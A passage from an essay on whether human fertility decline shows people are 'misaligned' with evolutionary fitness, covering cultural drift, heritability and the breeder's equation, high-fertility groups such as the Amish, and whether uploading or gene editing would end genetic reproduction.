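Drift is a better explanation for why low fertility persists than for why it began. French couples started having smaller families in the eighteenth century, when Europe still had many peasant cultures and frequent famine and war. Random drift should also have led some large modern countries towards bigger families, but hardly any have gone that way. Hanson could answer that a single world culture can drift in only one direction at a time. But then prestige or economics may explain most of the decline, and he seems to accept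 some of this. In *Hail Richerson & Boyd* he writes that their story about long career preparation explains today's world better than his own earlier theory about parents investing wealth in their children's status.

Some of his readers object to treating "maladaptive" as a criticism. One pointed out that the values most likely to spread when cultures compete may include caring less about outsiders, a value many people would not want to adopt. Having few children can also be good for the people who choose it, even if they pass on fewer genes.

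### A second process of selection

Another commenter on Overcoming Bias denied that culture is drifting at all, arguing instead that memes (ideas and habits that spread by imitation) are outcompeting genes for people's time and energy. The commenter compared memes to parasites that reduce their hosts' fertility. If that is right, a couple with one child are like the ant infected with a liver fluke, and their behaviour would be evidence of an infection but would reveal little about whether their motives are aligned with fitness.

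The comparison fits the way small-family habits spread, but it fits their effects on the people who adopt them less well. The ant gains nothing by climbing its blade of grass, whereas a woman who copies her colleagues and has one child may get a career she enjoys, and she can think it over and change her mind while she is still fertile. Colleran suggests that small families could also help a country compete, even as they reduce its citizens' fitness, because countries with low fertility tend to grow richer, which attracts migrants and imitators.

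It also matters whether culture has changed people's beliefs or their aims. A couple might want as many surviving grandchildren as possible but stop at two children because their neighbours have wrongly convinced them that a third would endanger the first two. Culture would have lowered their fitness, but their aim would still be close to fitness, and they would have the third child if they learned the truth. The Brazilian soap operas probably changed viewers' aims instead. Viewers saw attractive people with few children and apparently wanted lives more like theirs, and nothing suggests they came to believe that small families leave more descendants.

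A person who wanted fitness for its own sake could copy a glamorous character's clothes and slang, but would not copy her small family. So the two explanations are compatible. Small-family habits spread by their own selection process, and they can do so because most people have no strong wish for descendants that would keep them from adopting these habits.

Alan Rogers argued in *Does biology constrain culture* (1988) that the early models of harmful culture were inconclusive, partly because one set of them ignored that genes evolve alongside culture. If copying others regularly led people to have fewer children, genes for more careful copying should have spread. Newson and colleagues answer that selection might not have favored such genes, because human mothers have always depended on other people to help raise their young, and a woman who ignored her group's views about when to have a baby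 risked losing that help. While the group consisted largely of relatives, its advice was probably also good for her fitness. Following the norms of respected people was then a good proxy for fitness. Those people are now teachers, colleagues and actors, and natural selection has had only a few generations to respond to the change.

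## Will natural selection bring fertility back up?

Under the same modern conditions, some people have many more children than others. If genes contribute to the difference, the genes that lead to more children will become more common with each generation, and birth rates should eventually rise. Some people therefore see low fertility as a lag that selection will correct.

### The breeder's equation

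Animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with a short formula:

R = h² × S

R is the change in the trait's average over one generation. S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among parents, counting each parent once for every child, minus its average among everybody. h² is heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that comes from genetic differences.

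Suppose one woman has one child and another has three. The women average two children, but their four children come from families with an average size of 2.5, because three of them belong to the larger family. This difference of half a child is the selection differential for family size, which in general equals the variance divided by the mean. With a mean of 1.6 children and a variance of 1.6, it is one child. If heritability is 0.1, fertility rises by 0.1 children per generation and takes five generations, or about 150 years, to return from 1.6 to 2.1.

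With a heritability of 0.3, it would take less than two generations, so the timing depends heavily on this number. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reviews the estimates. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had. A daughter gets only half her genes from her mother, so doubling that figure gives a heritability of about 0.4, which is also what Fisher concluded. Most modern estimates lie between 0.2 and 0.4. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness* gives a range of 25% to 50% from twin and family studies. Studies that compare the DNA of unrelated people usually give lower figures, around 0.1, partly because they detect only the effects of common gene variants.

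Among Danish twins born from 1870 onwards, the heritability of fertility in women was close to zero before the demographic transition and rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 during it. A plausible reason is that a woman's fondness for babies made little difference to how many she had until she could choose the number. This would also explain why selection had not already removed the genes that now lead to fewer children, since they had barely affected family size before.

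### Projections with inheritance built in

When Collins and Page wrote, the United Nations assumed that fertility in countries that had completed the demographic transition would fluctuate around a long-term average. They replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3. Their model projects world fertility of 2.21 children per woman by the end of the century, compared with 1.82 in the UN's. In North America it reaches 2.67 instead of 1.85, and in Europe 2.46 instead of 1.83.

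These increases follow almost directly from one assumption. Collins and Page assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The selection differential is therefore always one child, and selection adds 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years, however high or low fertility already is. The equation has no term that counteracts this increase. Collins and Page acknowledge that new ways of living could delay the recovery, such as virtual reality so attractive that it changes how people interact.

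An earlier forecast of this kind has done badly. Collins (2013) proposed in *Fertility is going to go up*, a post about a paper written with Oliver Richards, that a recent rise in developed countries' birth rates was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. American fertility was then about 1.9 children per woman and is now about 1.6. Collins and Page's equation implies that selection added about 0.13 over those years, so other influences must have subtracted roughly 0.4.

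The table shows how long selection would take to bring fertility back from 1.6 to 2.1 if other causes were steadily lowering it.

| Heritability | No other change | Other causes subtract 0.1 per generation | Other causes subtract 0.2 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 generations | Never (stays at 1.6) | Never (keeps falling) |
| 0.2 | 2.5 generations | 5 generations | Never (stays at 1.6) |
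| 0.3 | 1.7 generations | 2.5 generations | 5 generations |

A decline of 0.2 children per generation would be slow by recent standards, but it would cancel or outweigh selection in two of the three rows.

*Correlations in fertility across generations*, a 2014 paper by Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, models the two forces together. People in the model inherit a preference for a small or large family, but they can adopt a small-family lifestyle only if they have seen somebody live that way. According to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, 80% of the model's population starts out with the low-fertility preference. Once a small-family lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among them and births fall. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, people who still want large families make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility recovers. But fertility can stay low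 if new small-family lifestyles keep appearing, because each one may attract some people who resisted the last.

In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson is sceptical of a rebound. He finds it suspicious that selection didn't reverse the population declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the fertility decline of the last few centuries, but is supposedly about to start working now. A co-author of the 2018 paper replied that this is a fair question, but that anyone who predicts a long decline must explain how culture can keep cancelling an effect that accumulates.

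The ancient cases are weak evidence, because fertility may have been barely heritable then. France is a better test. Most French couples were limiting their families by 1830, six or seven generations ago. Even with a heritability of 0.1, selection would have had time to add more than half a child per woman, yet French women now average about 1.6 children. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that, after adjusting for social background, the link between parents' and children's family sizes in France was only half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born about 35 years earlier. Most studies of other developed countries have found a stable or growing link, so France may be unusual. But it has had low fertility for longer than any other country, and selection hasn't brought large families back.

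### Which genes are spreading

Barban and colleagues searched for genetic variants linked to number of children in 343,072 people and to age at first birth in 251,151 people (*Genome-wide analysis identifies 12 loci influencing human reproductive behavior*, 2016). They found 12 places in the genome linked to one or both. The effects were tiny, and all the measured variants combined predicted less than 1% of the variation in number of children.

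Mathieson and colleagues (2023) studied 785,604 people in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection*, raising the number of places in the genome linked to reproductive success to 43. Many of these affect the timing of puberty, sex hormones, endometriosis or the age at menopause. Variants in the gene *ARHGAP27* are associated with having more children but a shorter reproductive life. Another variant, in genes that help the body make certain fatty acids, has been spreading for thousands of years and is still spreading.

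The clearest measurement of current selection is in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017). The study scored 109,120 people in Iceland, born between 1910 and 1975, on gene variants associated with more schooling. Women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, and men had 0.054 fewer. The women also had their first child about seven months later. Most of the effect remained among women with the same amount of schooling, so time spent at university doesn't fully explain it.

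The average score has been falling by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, which is fast for evolution but hardly affects the birth rate. Over a century the score would fall by 0.1 standard deviations, which would raise women's fertility by 0.1 × 0.084, or less than 0.01 children. The score captures only part of the genetic influence on schooling, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the full influence is declining nearly three times as fast. If its effect on births is also nearly three times as large, the increase would still be only about 0.07 children per century. Most of any recovery would have to come from other genes.

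This selection may also have already weakened. When Kong and colleagues left out children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the link between women's scores and how many children they had disappeared. Births at those ages have since become much rarer in rich countries, so a variant that used to spread by causing early pregnancies may no longer do so.

The direction of selection can differ between the sexes and between periods. In several Nordic and Estonian studies reviewed in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, more educated women had fewer children, while more educated men had more. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports that variants linked to schooling became more common over the long term, the opposite of the recent Icelandic trend. The breeder's equation predicts a steady rise in fertility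 only if the same genes keep producing larger families, and Collins and Page themselves cite evidence that the relevant genes may differ between countries.

Weaker natural selection could even be making it harder to have children. Henneberg and Rühli (2026), in *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, argue that a few generations of weaker selection against harmful mutations are enough to reduce people's biological ability to reproduce. New mutations accumulate slowly, so a large effect this soon seems unlikely. Women who want two children could also lose much of that ability and still have them, unless they start late.

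### When a large-family group grows

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that a population can shrink even if it includes a group with above-replacement fertility whose children tend to follow their parents. Let F be the number of daughters each woman in the group has, and p the fraction of them who stay in the group or keep its habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

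p × F < 1

They also give an example in which daughters can switch type in either direction. Women of the high-fertility type have 1.2 daughters on average, and the others have 0.33. 80% of the first group's daughters take after their mothers, and 25% of the second group's daughters switch to the high-fertility type. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes are strongly correlated, but the population still declines, in the long run by about 1.3% per generation. However, it would grow if 82% of the first group's daughters took after their mothers instead of 80%.

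The Amish are far above this threshold. Their North American population grew from about 6,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 now, doubling roughly every 20 years with very few converts. About 85% of their children stay Amish. If Amish women average six children, or about 2.9 daughters, p × F is roughly 2.5. If the same share stayed, the group would grow as long as women averaged more than about 2.4 children.

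The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, number about 1.4 million in Israel, a seventh of the population. Their numbers are growing by about 4% a year, and Haredi women have more than six children on average. Perhaps 10% to 15% of those who grow up Haredi leave, but even with those losses this group is also far above the threshold.

At their present growth rate, the Amish would number a billion in about 230 years. But growth on that scale would change how they live. Farmland is already too expensive for many young Amish couples, and farming families have the highest Amish birth rates. Haredi fertility, though still very high, has fallen from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s.

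Arenberg and colleagues found that fertility was falling in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. It was also falling in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, about the same decline as among other women. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. High fertility in a group today is therefore poor evidence that its descendants will have large families, though the Amish and the Haredim have maintained high fertility much better than most groups.

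The high fertility of the Amish, Haredim and Hutterites is almost certainly mostly cultural. American women had about seven children in 1800, so the Amish have largely kept a family size that their neighbours gave up. Many secular Israelis descend from the same Eastern European communities as the Haredim, only a few generations back, but have about a third as many children. Hutterite families shrank by roughly half in the second half of the twentieth century, much too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

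Genetic differences could still build up if the people who leave the community are those least suited to living in it. Suppose leaving depended entirely on one trait with a heritability of 0.3, and the 15% who scored lowest on it left in each generation. By the breeder's equation, the trait's average among those born into the community would rise by about 0.08 standard deviations per generation, or 0.8 after ten. Real departures also depend on friendships, marriage and luck, so any shift is probably much smaller. The selected trait might also be a liking for routine or obedience, which would do little to raise birth rates outside the community.

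### What a recovery would prove

If fertility returned to 2.1 because the genes of larger families had spread, that would count in humanity's favour under the outcome standard. It would support Cannell's confidence that the species will survive and show that low fertility can be self-limiting. But to argue that selection will correct the error is to assume that there is one. If today's small families left the most descendants, selection would not favour larger ones.

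A recovery in fertility would also be weak evidence about the motives of people alive today. When soot darkened the trees, dark moths replaced pale ones, but no pale moth changed colour. Similarly, selection can raise the birth rate without changing how many children anyone wants, because people inclined to have more children come to make up more of the population. A couple who stopped at two in 2026 would still have wanted two, even if the average family had three children by 2176.

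Their more fertile successors needn't want fitness either. Selection would favour any heritable trait that led to more births, such as a love of babies, carelessness with contraception or a later menopause. Of these, only the love of babies comes close to wanting descendants, and it would be another proxy, since someone born with a stronger love of babies might have a fourth child but might also be happy working in a nursery. Reliable contraception makes the wish for children matter more, so selection may well strengthen it. Sceptics may reply that if selection could easily have made people want more babies, it would have done so long ago, but a stronger wish for children would have made less difference to family size while sex regularly led to them.

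## Would people give up genetic reproduction if technology let them?

Until now, people have had to pass on their DNA to have descendants of their own, so their past behaviour can't fully show whether they care about the descendants or the genes. Some writers think the real test of human alignment will come in the future, when people may be able to have descendants, or go on living themselves, without any DNA.

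Soares asks parents to imagine that their children will soon live on as minds in a computer. Most parents would probably ask whether the children would still be themselves and whether they would be happy, rather than protest that the change destroys almost everything of value. Yudkowsky describes a milder offer, which would replace a child's DNA with a sturdier molecule carrying completely rewritten information and make the child healthier, a little cleverer and more cheerful. He expects many people who want children to accept, especially if their friends were doing it. The infertile Dutch and Belgian patients who would have given up the genetic tie for a slightly healthier child were answering a somewhat similar question.

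These offers concern motives. To show that humans will also fail by the outcome standard, the argument needs four premises:

1. The technology arrives.
2. Most people use it in ways that end or greatly reduce genetic reproduction.
3. Those who refuse don't come to predominate.
4. The result counts as a failure.

Even if each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only 24%.

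### Uploading a brain

Uploading would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to reproduce its activity, and with it the person's mind. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) discusses uploading alongside head transplants and freezing the brain after death.

The most advanced demonstrations of brain emulation involve insects. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body in March 2026, and the body walked and groomed itself. The model can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing the connections between its neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) reports that no method can yet simultaneously record every impulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's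 brain.

Researchers at Stanford plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. A general model of the brain wouldn't need to contain any particular person's memories, and Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could ever recover those from a preserved brain. Uploading a person is therefore far beyond anything researchers have done, though nobody has shown it to be impossible.

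Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked 128 people whether they would want to upload their minds. The participants first spent over an hour on a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from a television drama and a video game. Afterwards, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying. In a 2020 survey of 82 people, just over a quarter had said so. The difference could be due to the stories, or to chance, since both samples were small.

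Only 28% of the participants would accept surviving as a copy. Just over half wanted a physical body, and life as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular option. Participants ranked being there for loved ones after death as the top attraction of uploading, by a wide margin.

Uploading on one's deathbed reduces fitness little or not at all. A woman of 85 with three children and seven grandchildren has the same number of descendants whether she dies or moves to a computer, and she may be able to help the grandchildren for longer if she uploads. To test the second premise, researchers would have to ask young people whether they would upload before having children, or have digital children instead of genetic ones, which Thornton and colleagues didn't do.

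### Choosing and rewriting genes

Parents using IVF can already choose among their own embryos. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases, and some companies now use many gene variants to estimate an embryo's risk of common diseases or its likely intelligence. In The Network State Podcast's *From Biological Chance to Biological Choice*, Noor Siddiqui, the founder of the screening company Orchid, argues that Americans strongly support embryo screening. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the survey cited with the interview found that about three quarters of American adults approved of screening for physical diseases. Only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease.

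Far fewer people have used the newer tests. In Free Radicals Podcast's *Selecting the Superman*, a representative of one company promised statistics "once we have 10,000", presumably meaning customers. Even 10,000 would equal about 1% of the IVF babies born each year. The representative also expected some people to condemn such companies publicly but use them privately. If so, surveys would understate demand.

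Some people say they would go further and edit an embryo's genes. In a survey published in 2023 by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 28% of Americans said they would probably do this to improve a child's chance of attending a top university, if it were safe and free. 38% said the same about choosing among embryos.

Couples who choose among their embryos still reproduce genetically, since each embryo has half of its genes from each parent. Ordinary editing would barely change this. A person's genome differs from a standard reference genome at four to five million places. If doctors changed 1,000 of them in an embryo, the share of the child's genes that came from each parent would fall from 50% to about 49.99%. The demand for healthier or cleverer children is therefore weak evidence that people would abandon their genes. Demand for the complete genome rewrite that Yudkowsky describes would be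 better evidence, but nobody can offer one yet.

Small edits could still add up. If every generation replaced 1% of the gene variants it inherited, only half of today's variants would remain after about 70 generations, or some 2,000 years. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that rewriting people's genes would be terrible for evolution if its aim were to preserve the genes that humans have now. But natural selection also replaces existing variants, as it did with the wings of peppered moths. The difference is that an engineered variant would spread because parents liked its effects, whether or not it led to more offspring. (Editing an adult's blood or liver cells changes nothing in the next generation, because children don't inherit those cells.)

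### If people stopped dying of old age

Very long lives would also weaken the link between reproduction and the number of gene copies. Suppose nobody died and women had 1.5 children on average. Each generation would be three quarters the size of the last, but every earlier generation would still be alive. Relative to the first generation, the population would approach

1 + ¾ + (¾)² + (¾)³ + … = 4

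The population would therefore grow to four times the size of the first generation, though births would fall almost to zero. Measured by the number of gene copies, this is a success. But with almost no births or deaths, selection would nearly stop, and no gene could increase its share of the gene pool much after that.

When Thornton and colleagues asked participants to choose, 41% preferred extending their lives by a fixed length they could decide, over a third preferred immortality, and just under a quarter wanted neither. Some who turned down immortality expected it to be lonely or boring.

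### The people who refuse

Religious people seem less likely to upload. Laakasuo, Sundvall and Francis (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, summarise earlier research in which people with a greater fear of death were more likely to approve of uploading, while religious belief may have had the opposite effect. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* reports that traditionally religious people tended to disapprove, as did people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters. Religious people have larger families on average in many countries, so the people who refuse to upload might also have the most children.

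The p × F threshold for groups such as the Amish applies here too. The table shows what share of each generation must refuse to give up genetic reproduction for the number of refusers to stay constant.

| Children per refusing woman | Share of each generation that must refuse |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | 98% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 6 | 34% |

A community with Amish family sizes could lose almost two thirds of the children in every generation to uploading without shrinking, but a community with the family sizes typical of rich countries would shrink even if hardly anyone uploaded.

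Voluntary uploading is unlikely to end genetic reproduction altogether, because no technology has ever reached everyone and some peoples still avoid contact with industrial society. One commenter on Cannell's post expected selection to correct any temporary loss of interest in children. Another doubted that there would be enough time for this, since technology could transform humanity long before the genes of the people most eager to reproduce had spread through the population.

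Refusers would also need land, food and protection. If digital minds came to control most of the world's resources, the number of biological humans could depend on how much those minds chose to leave them, however many children the refusers wanted. Cannell is optimistic because he thinks most transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to move beyond the limits of the human body, would find ending biological life abhorrent. He also thinks a world of digital minds would no more end biology than biology ended geology. But unlike biology and geology, farms and data centres can compete for land and power.

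### Does uploading score zero?

If everyone uploaded their minds and nobody kept a body, no human DNA would remain. One commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* thought this would presumably count as zero fitness if we define fitness by literal DNA molecules, but added that we don't have to define it that way. Cannell replied that the genetic information matters rather than the molecule. He suggested that computers could store everyone's DNA compactly and use it to run vast numbers of simulated humans, so the information would multiply even without physical DNA.

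The commenter answered, much as one of Grace's readers did, that nothing in the past determines whether to count only DNA molecules or also accurate simulations of them. A world of uploads would score zero under the first rule and might score very high under the second.

Cannell's point about information is reasonable, but it applies to fewer futures than it seems to. An upload would reproduce the connections in a person's brain but needn't include their genome. Somebody could easily store the genome too, since it fits in about a gigabyte, but an archived file that doesn't affect anyone's offspring is no more a success for the genes than a jar of extra DNA would be. To count as a success, the genes would have to keep shaping new people, as they would in Cannell's simulations if the simulated people inherited them and reproduced.

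Digital minds might instead copy themselves directly. The copies would inherit the original's memories and personality, including much that the person had learned, and any genetic influence on them would be left over from the first brain. Another commenter thought that such a future would be an evolutionary success only if it were full of programs trying to make as many copies of themselves as possible. If people used their new freedom mostly for art, play and friendship, they would be acting much like couples who used their wealth for things other than large families.

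We can't judge this future by a gene's share of the gene pool, because when nobody has genes, that share is zero out of zero, which is undefined. Under Grace's broad target of existence, even a world of uploads could be a success. The fourth premise is therefore true only if fitness requires heredity through genes, whatever those genes are made of.

### Is the prediction circular?

Cannell's circularity objection applies to all these scenarios because none of them has happened. He compares good reasoning to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that revises theories only in response to observed data.

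Predicting that people would give up genetic reproduction is different from observing them do it. Using the prediction to support the general theory that minds abandon what selection shaped them for would be circular if that theory were the only reason to make the prediction. But the prediction can rest on separate evidence. One commenter pointed to transhumanists who already say they would leave their biological bodies as soon as they could. TekhneMakre's hope of ending the reign of DNA, stated in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, is another existing motive.

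Cannell's own hopes are similar evidence. He wrote that he hoped people's goals would eventually separate from genetic fitness: "Otherwise it's just be fruitful and multiply, forever." He conceded that he is somewhat misaligned with fitness if it means literal DNA, but not completely, since he was having a child.

Such statements may not predict what most people will do. One commenter said that nearly everyone whose views they knew wanted to move beyond biological life, but admitted that this group might not represent humanity. Cannell said that people's opinions in 1900 would have been little help in predicting 2023. The uploading surveys also suggest that enthusiasm is much weaker outside these circles.

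The same commenter proposed two hypotheses about the future. In World A, human drives serve fitness only while conditions stay fairly close to those in which they evolved and people have limited power. In World B, those drives keep serving fitness no matter what people become able to do. Cannell answered that the ancestral environment ended about 10,000 years ago and that the human population has exploded since.

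That is fairly weak evidence for World B, because the population could have grown in either world. If the two worlds start out equally likely, and in World A there was a one-in-four chance that the drives would have failed badly by now, then the fact that they haven't failed lowers the probability of World A only from 50% to 43%. Low fertility in rich countries is evidence for World A, since people there have more power over reproduction than anyone before them and use it to have small families.

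Yudkowsky mocks the inference from "it hasn't happened" to "it won't" by noting that, before 2024, no calendar had ever shown that year. A reply quoted in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* makes a similar complaint about optimism over AI. The calendar comparison is unfair in one respect, because we know why years follow one another but have no comparable theory of what people will want. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Cannell can't assume that the success will last either.

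### Technologies that could raise births

New technology could also help people have more genetic children. An artificial womb that carried a pregnancy from start to finish would let women without a uterus, single men and male couples have children without a surrogate. Combined with eggs and sperm made from other cells, it would remove most of the biological limits on family size. No artificial womb tested so far comes close to carrying a full pregnancy. In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept extremely premature lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, and such devices are meant for premature babies.

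An artificial womb would probably raise births only modestly, because it would replace nine months of pregnancy but not the roughly eighteen years of raising a child. The most common obstacles people mention, such as money, housing and the lack of a partner, would also mostly remain. But it would greatly raise the number of children people *could* have. If a rich couple could have fifty children this way and chose to have three instead of two, they would have more descendants than before but fall much further short of the fitness they could achieve.

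Space settlement could increase human numbers far more. No other animal can leave Earth unless people take it along, so if humans settled even a few other worlds, they could eventually vastly outnumber every other large animal. If a future civilisation supported a million times as many minds as there are people today, and only one in a thousand was a biological human, there would still be about eight trillion humans, a thousand times the present population, even though nearly everyone had given up genes. That would be a spectacular success by Cannell's standard, but by TekhneMakre's it would still show that most people had wanted something else.

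Digital minds would have an advantage in filling the new territory, since they don't need air, food or gravity. Humans would fill it only if they had enough children. A settlement of 10,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1,400 years to reach eight billion, and that growth rate takes about 2.8 children per woman if few die young. At 1.5 children per woman, the settlement would begin to shrink within a few generations, however much room it had.
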